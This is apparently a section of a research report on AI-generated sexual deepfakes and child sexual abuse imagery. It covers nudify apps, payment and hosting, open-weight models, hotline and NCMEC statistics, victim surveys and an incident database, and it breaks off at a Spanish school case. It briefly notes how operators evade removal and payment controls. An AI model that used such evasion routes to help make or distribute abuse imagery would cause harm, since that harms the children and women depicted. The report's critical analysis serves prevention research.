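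By April the Tech Transparency Project had found new nudify apps. The apps in its second audit, *Dangerous by Design*, had 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue, and the stores rated 31 of them suitable for minors. The two audits covered different lists of apps, so the lower download figure in the second does not indicate a decline. 404 Media reports that paid advertisements for nudify apps appeared at the top of three searches in Apple's store, where Apple sells the advertising. Both stores' autocomplete functions suggested further search terms.

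The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's own searches of both stores found numerous nudify apps in March 2026 but none in June, using the same search terms. This improvement followed repeated public audits, but searching by name finds only apps that advertise what they do.

The audit of 155 face-swap services described earlier shows how much such a search can miss. Those services were apps from the same two stores and presented themselves as harmless fun. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*, 109 could make sexual images without consent, and another 16 refused some attempts but not all. The remaining 30 presumably refused every time. Since the developers of 30 cheap novelty apps can block such images, Apple and Google could reasonably require the same of every face-swap app they list. They would have to test what each app does, which is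 more work than searching its description for banned words.

Outside the stores, removal has had less effect. The institute found at least 36 nudify bots on one large messaging app. When the company removes a bot, a new one soon replaces it, and some bots' descriptions already include instructions on where to go if the bot is removed.

### Payment and web hosting

Cutting off payment should hurt any business, and the 47 attorneys general also wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay. Two surveys recorded which payment methods nudify sites displayed or accepted:

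| Payment method | Gibson and colleagues (20 sites) | Institute for Strategic Dialogue (181 sites) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptocurrency | 17 (85%) | 24 (13%) |
| PayPal | 8 (40%) | 20 (11%) |
| Bank cards | 7 (35%) | Visa named on 19, Mastercard on 14 |

The two surveys don't show that cryptocurrency has gone out of use, because their methods differed. Gibson and colleagues went through each site by hand, while the institute scanned most of its sites with software, which misses payment details that appear only at the checkout. A card logo also doesn't prove that a site can take cards, since some sites may display one to look trustworthy.

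The institute's researchers then examined 28 of the busier sites by hand, without buying anything. They found that some card payments passed through intermediaries and reached the seller as cryptocurrency, so a bank might never see what the customer had bought. At least four sites took a messaging app's own currency, which customers can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. Both companies ban apps that make non-consensual nudes, but customers can still use their payment systems indirectly to pay for such images.

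These detours suggest that card companies' rules cause operators some trouble. An awkward checkout probably also loses customers, particularly teenagers without cryptocurrency. But no survey has followed a service before and after a payment firm dropped it, so the size of the effect is unknown. Payment controls also can't prevent the first few images if they are free, so a pupil who wants one picture of one classmate may never have to pay.

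Web hosting is more concentrated than payment. Cloudflare delivered or protected 104 of the 181 sites and a second company handled another 28, so two firms served nearly three quarters of the sample. An earlier Indicator audit, which Ding and colleagues cite, found that Amazon and Cloudflare served a similar share, 62 of 85 nudify sites. The institute says there is no evidence that these firms know what their customers do. Two firms could disrupt most of the market for a while, but the institute also found that many sites share an operator, and an operator with several domains and portable software can move quickly. The institute expects that providers would have to act together and continue doing so.

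The only large test of this kind was at least partly accidental. In May 2025 the biggest website for sexual deepfakes, with more than 650,000 users, closed permanently after a service provider dropped it and it lost data. It has not come back, which is a better result than most removals have. The site had itself grown out of an earlier removal, in 2018, when a large discussion platform banned its deepfake community and many of the members moved to the site. The 2025 closure took away a huge archive and a meeting place, but people kept making new images, as the traffic to nudify sites that October shows.

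None of these controls affects someone who already has a model on a home computer. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes users of one anonymous forum who follow shared guides, download free software and generate images themselves. They don't need an account, an app store or payment.

### The dispute over open weights

Some critics conclude that developers should not publish capable image models at all, or should publish only models trained without sexual content. But people can adapt an open model to their own work, run it without sending private pictures to a company, and keep using it if the developer raises its prices or closes. Much of the research on safeguards also depends on open models, including the tests of concept erasure and the search for abuse among Grok's pictures.

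The main counterargument is that nobody can recall a model once it is released. Hawkins and colleagues accept that developers of open models can't completely prevent deepfakes, because further training is so effective.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that to be useful, filtered training data and stricter rules on sharing sites need only deter the many abusers who won't retrain a model. One objection is that unfiltered models are already available, so filtering new ones changes little.

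Data from Hawkins and colleagues count against that objection. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when a developer released a new and better family of open-weight models, even though Stable Diffusion had already been available for two years. Among the add-ons they examined on the first sharing site, 35% of those for the new family depicted real people, compared with 11% of those for Stable Diffusion. The timing doesn't prove that the release caused the jump, because the site may have been growing anyway. But these users would have had little reason to switch if older models had satisfied them. Developers can therefore still affect how easy abuse is each time they release a model.

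Nudify services are harder to deter by filtering models, because their operators have the money and technical skill to retrain a filtered model. Some don't need a modern model. Ding and Suresh point out that older face-swap and undressing programs learned from far smaller collections of images. Filtering the next open model would do more to deter amateurs working alone than businesses that serve thousands of amateurs. Those businesses are more exposed to action by app stores, payment firms and web hosts.

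Kale and colleagues say that makers of nudify apps use openly released models. The services don't disclose which models they run, and Ding and colleagues found no study that traces individual services to their models. If most services turned out to rely on two or three recent open model families, the developers of those families would have more influence over this market than anyone has yet shown.

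## Counts from hotlines and company reports

Surveys of nudify services and altered models can count visitors and downloads, but not the images people make with them. Hotlines come closer to counting images because their staff look at them. The most widely quoted figures on AI CSAM come from the IWF in Britain and NCMEC in the United States. The IWF counts an item only after its analysts have assessed it, while NCMEC counts companies' reports as they arrive. Most of NCMEC's AI-related reports for 2025 came from a single automated scan that was almost always wrong.

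### How an image enters the IWF's figures

The IWF takes reports from the public, and it is one of the few hotlines whose analysts are also allowed to search for abuse images themselves. An analyst opens a web address, which can hold many images and videos, decides whether any of them break UK law, and records each one that does.

The IWF treats an AI image like a photograph if it could pass for one. It counts cartoons and other visibly artificial pictures separately, as "prohibited" images. Analysts grade realistic items by severity. Category A, the most severe, covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, and sadism. Category B covers non-penetrative sexual activity, and Category C covers other indecent images.

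Analysts label an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggests that it is. They count a convincing fake without either clue as an ordinary abuse image, so the Internet Watch Foundation warns that the true number of AI items may be higher.

Hotlines may be undercounting AI-generated images by a large margin. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a total of 449,298 child abuse images for 2025, of which analysts labelled 4,586, or 1%, as AI-generated. If just 1% of the remaining images were also AI-generated but unrecognised, they would add about 4,450 to the AI count and nearly double it. The real share is unknown but probably grows as generators improve, so the labelled count could fall in a year when offenders made more images than ever.

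### One pair of years, four growth rates

The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14% rise in realistic AI items between 2024 and 2025. Counting in other units gives very different results for the same two years. The 2024 figure for still images can be calculated by subtraction.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
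| Realistic AI images and videos | 7,063 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Videos alone | 13 | 3,443 | About 265 times as many |
| Still images alone | About 7,050 | 4,586 | Down 35% |

Reports rose much faster than items because the average report contained about 37 items in 2024 and only 16 in 2025. Some creators generate large sets of pictures of the same child, so a few of these sets can add thousands of items to one year's total. The growth rate also depends on the period chosen. The Japan Times reported a 400% rise in webpages with AI material for the first half of 2025, from 42 to 210.

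A hotline's count depends on four things, only one of which is the amount of abuse material:

Items counted = items made × share posted where analysts can look × share of those they find × share they can label

The count doubles if analysts search twice as effectively, even if offenders have made nothing extra, and it falls if offenders move from open websites to encrypted messaging. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* acknowledges that the video total depends partly on where analysts search and what the public reports. Counts also depend on what an organisation chooses to include. The IWF's annual figures for 2024 exclude its own analysts' study of AI images on one dark-web forum.

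The rise in videos is still probably real. The first fully synthetic videos analysts saw, in early 2024, were jerky and unconvincing. Several open video models came out in 2025, and analysts say offenders started using them immediately. Some offenders who made still images may have switched to video, which would help explain why the count of stills fell, but the IWF doesn't record whether they did.

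The size of the rise is much less certain than its direction because the 2024 baseline was only 13 videos. If analysts had missed 100 videos that year, the true increase would have been about thirtyfold instead of 265-fold.

### The first half of 2026

In October 2026, the IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first six months of the year than in all of 2025. It found 6,310 in those six months, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives 4,512 for all of 2025, while the IWF's annual data gives 4,586. The half-year total is 40% higher than the first figure and 38% higher than the second.

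Those 2025 figures include only still images. Including videos, the 2025 total was 8,029, so bdnews24 overstates the overall volume of material when it reports that it has already passed last year's.

The count of still images was also low in 2025. If the IWF keeps finding them at the pace it has so far in 2026, it will have found about 12,600 by the end of the year, which is 2.8 times the 2025 figure but only 1.8 times the 2024 one. That would still be a steep rise, but the count alone is not enough to tell how much of it would come from more abuse and how much from more searching.

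Reports from children, which don't depend on analysts' searches, have also increased. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, had received more reports of faked or manipulated images by October than in all of 2025. But the increase could also be because more children have heard of the service.

### Are the AI videos more extreme?

The IWF placed 65% of the AI videos it assessed in 2025 in Category A, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. It concludes that offenders are using AI to create more violent material. That is plausible, because a generator can produce scenes that an offender could otherwise film only by abusing a child.

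The gap could also come partly from where analysts found the videos. The AI label depends on the source, and people who openly describe their videos as AI-generated may gather on forums that favour extreme material. Videos from one maker also probably resemble each other, so 3,443 videos give much less information than 3,443 independent cases would.

In the first half of 2025, 1,006 of 1,286 AI videos (78%) were in Category A. If those early figures still stand, the share fell to about 57% in the second half. That drop of 21 percentage points is almost as large as the full-year gap between AI videos and other videos, but 57% is still well above the 43% for other videos.

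The claim that AI material is more extreme holds better for videos than for still images. AI still images were more likely than others to be in Category A (23% against 15%), but also more likely to be in Category C (64% against 50%), which includes nude or partly nude posing.

### What NCMEC's 1.5 million reports contain

US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, more than 99% of them from companies. A report may contain several files, a conversation or almost nothing. Staff review the files that need a human decision, and hash matching recognises copies of files they have already labelled. Fewer than half of the images and only 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique.

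NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports in 2023, when it received 4,700. It received 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the latest figure:

| Type of report | Number in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1.1 million |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | More than 133,000 |
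| Users trying to generate AI CSAM by uploading a file and typing a prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse images that other companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |

These categories add up to about 1.43 million, and rounding may explain the difference from the total. The category closest to what most people would call "reports of AI-generated abuse images" has about 7,000 reports, or 0.5% of the total.

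NCMEC also publishes a larger figure of more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI CSAM. This is the sum of the rows with 145,000, 30,000 and 7,000 reports. The 145,000 reports, about 80% of the total, have no text prompt. NCMEC describes them as users "using GAI to engage or alter a CSAM file", which could include asking a chatbot to describe an abuse image as well as making images. The number of reports in which someone obtained a new image could be close to 7,000 or many times higher.

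### Amazon's scan

Amazon checks images and videos from the public web for known abuse material before it trains its models on them. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the company used hash matching and set an "over-inclusive threshold", accepting more false alarms to miss less abuse material. Amazon reported what the software flagged to NCMEC.

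In an April 2026 letter to Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) gave the results of a later human review. Of 1,098,047 flags, 4,376 were CSAM and 1,093,671 (99.60%) were not.

Precision = 4,376 ÷ 1,098,047 ≈ 0.4%

Only about one flag in 250 was correct. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, the software wrongly flagged only about one harmless item in 1,800, but most flags were still wrong because abuse images were far rarer than that.

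The loose threshold made sense for cleaning training data, because a company with billions of pictures loses almost nothing by discarding 250 harmless ones for each abuse image it removes. It made far less sense for deciding what to report to a body that passes cases to the police. Amazon could have deleted everything the software flagged and reported only the images a person had confirmed. At 30 seconds an image, checking all 1.1 million would have taken about 9,000 hours, roughly a year's work for five people.

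NCMEC could not act on the reports in any case, because they did not include the file, its hash or the place where Amazon had found it. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that NCMEC had made clear to Amazon that the reports were "inactionable". Amazon has since withdrawn the false reports, given NCMEC the web addresses it could find for the confirmed images, and changed its detection system.

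The 99.60% is Amazon's own finding, and NCMEC could not have checked it from the reports, which contained no files. The 4,376 images also do not represent all the abuse material in the data, because the scan looked only for known images.

### How one number acquired three meanings

The public first heard of these reports in July 2025, when The New York Times wrote that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. The article ran under a headline saying that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet". Amazon had sent 380,000 of the reports and OpenAI 75,000. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that the newspaper ran a correction the next day to say that the figure also included attempts to create material. The correction did not mention training data.

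Bloomberg's investigation gave a second explanation in January 2026. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. The software had compared files with a database of known images of real victims. Riana Pfefferkorn, who proposed the safe harbour for testers, wrote to NCMEC the same day. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that at least 78% of the 485,000 reports therefore involved no AI-generated abuse images. A third explanation came in April, when Amazon's review showed that almost none of the flagged files were abuse images of any kind.

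Pfefferkorn puts much of the blame on the reporting form, which has a single box marked "Generative AI". A company might tick it because a user generated an abuse image, typed a request for one or uploaded a real photograph to a chatbot, or because the company itself found old abuse images in training data. Unless the company adds an explanation, these reports look identical. In February 2025, months before the figures reached the press, NCMEC told Pfefferkorn and a colleague that companies used the box in different ways. That autumn, NCMEC published a blog post that described an "alarming increase" without breaking it down.

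Because of this misunderstanding, a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim that AI material had proliferated, and Amazon's models looked unusually prone to producing abuse images. The company was actually screening its training data, and it says it knows of no case in which its models generated such images.

NCMEC replied that it was already modernising the form, but that even with a better form, the data would depend on what companies choose to enter. It also said it had learned of the false positives only the week before. NCMEC could not have known that the flags were false, but it knew the box was ambiguous and could have said so when it released the total.

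Pfefferkorn goes too far in the other direction when she concludes that reports of AI-generated CSAM are "very low-volume" and that there was never a massive increase. She relies on McNulty's remark that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". NCMEC's full-year breakdown lists about 330,000 such reports, and 133,000 of them are too vague to classify. These figures neither establish nor rule out a massive increase in AI-generated images.

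Without Amazon's scan, AI-related reports still grew about fivefold, from 67,000 in 2024 to 330,000 in 2025. Amazon's AI division also filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and if all of those were marked as AI-related, the growth elsewhere was about ninefold. Both figures are far below the apparent 22-fold rise to 1.5 million. Some of the growth may have come from companies that started searching more thoroughly or marking reports as AI-related more often.

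### Who reports, and how well

A company that searches its service thoroughly will file more reports than one that barely looks, even if both services are equally abused. High numbers can therefore reflect diligence, carelessness or, as with Amazon, both. Just over 300 companies filed reports in 2025, and five of them filed more than three quarters of the total, so one company's new software can change the national trend.

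Laws also affect how many reports companies make. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025. NCMEC attributes this to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that made companies report trafficking and online enticement as well as CSAM. Trafficking happened before the law too, but companies had no duty to report it.

Some companies send reports that investigators can't use. NCMEC named 12 that filed at least 100 reports in 2025, more than half of which lacked the information needed to work out where the offence took place. They include Amazon's AI division, xAI, the chatbot company Character Technologies and Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software. In April 2026, Senator Grassley opened an inquiry into eight large companies' reporting. NCMEC has since told him that all eight have significantly improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation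 Yields Child Safety Results*.

Better reports will help the police, but they will make the 2026 counts hard to compare with those from 2025. If Amazon's new filters work, the number of AI-related reports could fall by a million without any decline in abuse.

### The labelling gap

Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated. Companies labelled just over 11,000, although NCMEC added an option for this to the form in October 2023. This is a large undercount of AI-generated files, even though far too many reports in the same system were marked as AI-related.

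There are several possible reasons. A social platform that catches a file by hash matching knows the file is on a list, but not how it was made. Many reports are automated, so nobody at the company may have looked at the picture. Companies may also hesitate to call an image synthetic because a mistake could lead the police to give a real child's case lower priority. NCMEC's figures don't show which of these reasons matters most.

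The gap leaves NCMEC's staff to sort generated images from photographs before investigators can decide which cases are urgent. It also means that a count based on companies' labels would miss most of the AI-generated files that NCMEC has found. NCMEC's count is probably too low as well, since its staff face the same convincing fakes as the IWF's analysts.

### A minimum without a rate

The firmest conclusions come from files that trained staff have examined. The IWF has found thousands of pieces of realistic AI CSAM on the sites it can reach, and NCMEC has found well over 100,000 files. Some of this material shows real children, including more than 275 victims whom NCMEC has identified. Girls appear in 97% of the AI images from 2025 in which IWF analysts recorded the child's sex, and the most common apparent age is seven to ten.

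Apart from labelling mistakes, these counts are minimums, because they leave out whatever nobody found or recognised. The exception is NCMEC's figure of 1.5 million, which includes more than a million reports that Amazon has withdrawn. Adding the IWF's files to NCMEC's would not give a better total, because it could count the same image twice.

None of these counts gives the rate at which safeguards fail, because calculating it would require the number of attempts, which only the operator of a service could know. The IWF's 1% is the AI share of the abuse images its analysts recorded, and the share among all abuse images online could be quite different. Images that people make with an open-weight model on their own computers are counted only if they reach a platform or website where someone detects them.

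The counts also rarely show which generator made an image. Metadata sometimes names the model, but users can remove it. The best clue is what offenders write on dark-web forums, where IWF analysts have seen advice not to use cloud services such as Grok's image generator because the operator could trace users. Some forums ban anyone who tries. These warnings and bans suggest that open-weight models are the main source of the images on those forums. They are weaker evidence about images made elsewhere, because people such as teenagers using nudify apps have little reason to join these forums.

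## Surveys of victims and collections of reported incidents

Many of the fake nudes that pupils share at school are never reported to hotlines. Surveys can find such cases by asking people whether anyone has made or shared a fake sexual image of them. In surveys between 2023 and 2026, the share who said yes ranged from under 2% to 8%, with much of the variation due to how the questions were worded.

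### One survey of adults, two rates

In May and June 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries, including Australia, Mexico, South Korea and the US. Two papers report the results. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2.2% of respondents said someone had made deepfake pornography of them (1.2%), shared it (1.3%) or threatened to share it (1.2%). *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports that 8.0% said someone had made a digitally altered nude or sexual image of them.

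Both rates come from the same people in the same sitting. The 8.0% said that, since they turned 18, someone had altered their face or body in an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. The survey then asked them whether the material was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. Only those who answered yes to both count towards the lower rates.

A woman whose classmate turned her holiday photograph into a nude would be counted in the 8.0% but not the 2.2%, because her image is a still. The same is true of a man whose friends pasted his head onto a naked body with ordinary photo software. The share of adults who knew that someone had used AI to make a sexual image of them was probably between 1.2% and 8.0%, and these questions can't narrow it further. Some victims may not have recognised the term "deepfake pornography", since only 28.1% of respondents knew even a little about it. The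 survey is also more than three years old and predates several of the tools described earlier.

### Children and teenagers

The largest estimate for children comes from UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026). At least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year, according to rates from household surveys of children aged 12 to 17 and their parents or carers, scaled up to whole populations. In some of the countries the rate was one child in 25. UNICEF's statement doesn't give the rates for the other countries or the wording of the question.

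Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) found that 6% of young people had been direct victims of deepfake nudes. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) cites that figure and reports a newer survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. In that survey, 44% had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated, and 11% to 12% of those, or about 5% of all the teenagers, had seen such content of themselves. The 5% figure isn't quite a victimisation rate, because some of them may have made the pictures themselves, and the survey's definition of sexual content included people in revealing clothing.

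The most detailed questions come from an Australian survey. Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. Of these, 6.4% said someone had ever shared sexual images of them without consent. When that group was asked "Did any of these incidents involve the use of any AI?", 26.0% said yes, which is about 1.7% of all respondents.

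| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Umbach and colleagues, 2024 paper | Adults, 10 countries | Deepfake pornography made, shared or threatened since age 18 | 2.2% |
| Umbach and colleagues, 2025 paper | The same adults | Digitally altered nude or sexual image made since age 18 | 8.0% |
| UNICEF | Ages 12 to 17, 11 countries | Image turned into a sexual deepfake in the past year | 4% in some countries |
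| Thorn | Young people | Direct victim of deepfake nudes | 6% |
| Common Sense Media | Ages 13 to 17, US | Has seen AI-generated sexual content of themselves | About 5% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Ages 16 to 18, Australia | Sexual images shared without consent, with AI involved | About 1.7% |

The Australian rate is probably too low, because Cubitt and colleagues counted every "I don't know" answer as a case without AI. It also leaves out images that someone made but never shared. But the survey's explanation of what it meant to "involve" AI included fake voices and chatbots, so some of these cases may have involved a real photograph and an AI-written message.

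Cubitt and colleagues report the same rate as UNICEF, one in 25, but the two figures measure different things, so neither confirms the other. Cubitt and colleagues' figure counts respondents and their friends together, covers their whole childhood, and includes cases in which adults used AI while asking a child for sexual talk or pictures.

### Asking about other people

Teenagers give higher figures when asked about people they know than about themselves. In Thorn's survey, 13% knew someone who had been a target, about twice the share who were victims themselves. Nation.Cymru's *60% of children worried about AI being used to make inappropriate images* reports that 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds in Britain said they had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others.

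These answers don't show how many victims there are, because many people may be describing the same case. In October 2023, boys at a high school in New Jersey made fake nudes of more than 30 female classmates. If the school had 1,000 pupils, about 3% were victims, but nearly every pupil could truthfully say they knew one.

Some surveys also ask who makes the images. Common Sense Media found that 8% of American teenagers had created AI-generated sexual content, 11% of boys and 4% of girls. In Australia, only 1.7% said they had used AI to generate pornographic content. American teenagers may do this more often, but the American survey also used a much wider definition. A boy who put a celebrity in a bikini might say yes to the American question and no to the Australian one. Neither figure shows how many made an image of a real person without consent.

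### Victims who don't know, and answers that are wrong

Surveys find cases that hotlines miss because most victims never tell an authority. Of the 288 Australians who had experienced image sharing or sexual approaches from an adult, about a third told no other person. Among those who told someone or something, 13.2% (roughly 9% of all the victims) told an authority such as a teacher, the police or a reporting line, while 18.7% told an AI chatbot. In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of adults who had experienced any kind of image-based sexual abuse had told nobody.

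Survey respondents can report only what they know about. If a stranger makes a nude image from a woman's photograph and keeps it, or posts it on a forum she never visits, she will answer that it has not happened to her. This error always lowers the reported rate, by an unknown amount.

Mistaken answers can raise a survey's estimate of how many people are victims. Suppose 2% of 10,000 people are victims and all 200 say so. If 1% of the other 9,800 tick "yes" by accident or as a joke, that adds 98 false cases. The survey then reports about 3% instead of 2%, and about a third of the people it counts as victims are not. Classifiers that look for rare images have the same problem. Survey companies remove people who answer too fast or fail attention checks, which helps, but someone who pays attention and answers "yes" as a joke will pass.

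The online panels may also be skewed by who chose to respond. Cubitt and colleagues sent 39,196 invitations and got 1,894 responses. They weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex and location, but weighting can't correct the results if victims were more or less willing than others to take part.

### Why do men and boys report so much of it?

Women made up about 81% of the targets in the sample of Grok's images on X, and girls appear in nearly all the AI images that the IWF's analysts assess. In the ten-country survey, by contrast, men reported being targeted at higher rates than women. 9.4% of men and 6.6% of women said someone had made an altered sexual image of them, and 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women reported deepfake pornography.

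Cubitt and colleagues go further and conclude that AI-facilitated victimisation "disproportionately targeted boys". Among those whose sexual images someone had shared, 37.5% of boys said AI was involved, compared with 19.7% of girls. But fewer boys had their images shared (5.0%, against 7.5% of girls), so the difference nearly disappears as a share of everyone surveyed, at about 1.9% of boys (roughly 18) and 1.5% of girls (roughly 13). The gap was larger for sexual approaches by adults, which need not involve a fake image.

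The surveys and the image counts may differ for several reasons. Women may be less likely to know about the images, particularly if strangers make them for their own use. Men may count crude jokes between friends, and one Australian man in the ten-country survey described his experience as army friends having a laugh. Offenders who blackmail boys with fake nudes have to show them the picture, so those victims always know. Men may also answer less carefully. The surveys can't separate these explanations, so they don't show that men are the main targets.

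### Children who ask for help

Since 2025, children who use Report Remove, the British takedown service, have been able to say that they think an image is fake. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives the results:

| | All of 2025 | January to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports with at least some imagery the child believed was faked | 397 | 420 |
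| Of these, reports in which analysts found illegal imagery | 221 | 268 |

The monthly rate of reports roughly doubled. Part of the rise could come from children getting used to an option that was new in 2025.

The Internet Watch Foundation describes these as AI or otherwise manipulated images that its analysts confirmed, but the analysts confirmed only that the imagery was illegal. The child said the imagery was fake. The child is often the best witness, because she knows whether she posed for such a picture, but a frightened child might call a real picture fake. "Faked" also includes ordinary photo editing.

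These children are very probably a small fraction of those affected. If only 1% of a million teenagers were victims, that would be 10,000 teenagers.

NCMEC's figure of more than 275 identified victims in 2024 and 2025 is smaller still, but it comes with better information about the offenders. In many cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to the child. This may be partly because police who arrest a man can look for his victims among the children he knows. Other offenders were strangers, usually blackmailers. In some of these cases, a child refused to send a nude, and the offender generated one and used it to demand real pictures.

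### Does a fake image hurt as a real one does?

Victims of synthetic images describe humiliation, anxiety, a sense of violation and a loss of control over their own image, according to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). Common Sense Media cites reports of depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts. The girls in New Jersey had to keep attending classes with the boys who had made the pictures. In Louisiana, a middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making fake nudes of her and her friends.

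These accounts prove that a synthetic image can do severe harm, but they can't show whether it usually does as much harm as a real one, because people who suffered badly are more likely to speak to a researcher or reporter. Answering that would require comparing victims of synthetic images with victims of real images that had spread equally far.

The ten-country survey comes closest in size, but its results on harm combine altered images with secret filming, theft, threats and sharing. Across all of these, 61.4% of victims reported at least one harm and 33.4% said their mental health had suffered. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health. Among 274 people who wrote their own answer, 74% described no impact, and some explained that the pictures had never circulated. Umbach and colleagues recorded which acts each victim had experienced, so they might be able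 to report the results for altered images separately.

The public judges real intimate images somewhat more harshly than deepfakes. On a five-point scale of whether an act should be a crime, respondents rated sharing a real intimate image 0.27 points higher than sharing deepfake pornography of an ordinary person. They rated secretly filming someone 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake, about twice the gap for sharing. Most respondents were not victims, so these ratings are evidence of attitudes rather than of injury. But the smaller gap for sharing makes sense if much of the damage comes from what other people see and think.

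Interviews with 15 women in Bangladesh, reported in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), support that explanation. The women were aged 18 to 45, and the researchers did not select them for being victims. They most feared how fast a fake could spread and pass for evidence. They also expected people to blame and punish the woman in it even when everyone knew it was fake. If they are right, proving that an image is synthetic would not restore her reputation. Fifteen interviews in one country can't show how common this is elsewhere.

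A real image may cause harm that a synthetic one does not, because making it can involve abuse or a partner's betrayal. For survivors of child abuse, synthetic images may also cause harm that real ones do not. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* says that new synthetic scenes might distort a survivor's memory of what happened, but that it isn't yet clear whether such material produces a distinct pattern of trauma.

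The threat of deepfakes also affects people who have never been targets. Two thirds of the American teenagers were at least somewhat worried that someone would make a deepfake of them. Of those, 38% had become more careful about what they posted, 30% had made their accounts private and 9% had deleted accounts.

### What 1,331 reported incidents have in common

Surveys measure how many people are affected but provide little detail about how each case happened. Incident databases collect news stories, lawsuits and regulators' announcements about individual cases. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

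The collection covers every kind of AI, including driverless cars and school weapon detectors. Sexualisation (316 incidents) and sexual exploitation (131) together make up a third of it. Two researchers read each report and assigned it one harm to the child, one harm to society and one "primary failure", the failure most directly involved. They settled disagreements by discussion.

| Type of primary failure | Incidents | Share |
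| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment, governance and human factors | 779 | 58.5% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22.3% |
| Model behaviour or technical fault | 196 | 14.7% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4.4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that harm to children occurs mostly alongside misuse and failures of deployment and governance, rather than defects in the model, and that testing models is not enough to anticipate it.

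On a sample of 150 incidents, agreement between the coders was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures, where 1 is perfect. Both are below 0.80, the usual threshold for a firm conclusion, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failures provisional. The coders disagreed most about whether a case broke social norms or regulations, and about whether a use was improper or malicious. Each of those pairs falls within a single row of the table, so such disagreements don't change the totals. Model faults would draw level with the top two rows combined only if 440 of those 1,076 incidents moved, which ordinary coding mistakes are unlikely to cause.

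The rule of one failure per incident is a bigger problem. When a boy uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate, the most direct failure is his misuse, so the app's failure to block it goes uncounted. Almost any deliberate abuse will be recorded as misuse, however bad the model's safeguards were. The boundary between a model and its deployment is also unclear. When a Snapchat chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, Jiao and colleagues classified the incident as a breach of social norms. A developer could reasonably call that a model failure, and could test for it before launch.

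Press coverage probably pushes the results in the same direction. A reporter can find out who made a picture and how the school responded, but rarely what the training data contained or which filter failed. Lawsuits and regulators' announcements are about broken rules. When a filter works, there is no incident to report, so the collection can't show how much harm model safeguards prevent. The researchers also didn't record which company supplied each system, so the collection doesn't show whether the systems involved had been "safe by benchmark".

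The narrower claim still holds despite these objections. Many of these cases involve people whom a test of the model's answers to its own user would not cover. The study doesn't show that improving the models would achieve less than improving the rules around them.

### The girls of Almendralejo

In 2023, pupils at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial nudify app to turn photographs of clothed female classmates into fake nudes, which then spread through the pupils' messaging groups. The girls had never used the app, so they had not accepted any terms or seen any warnings, and they had no account whose settings a parent could have changed.

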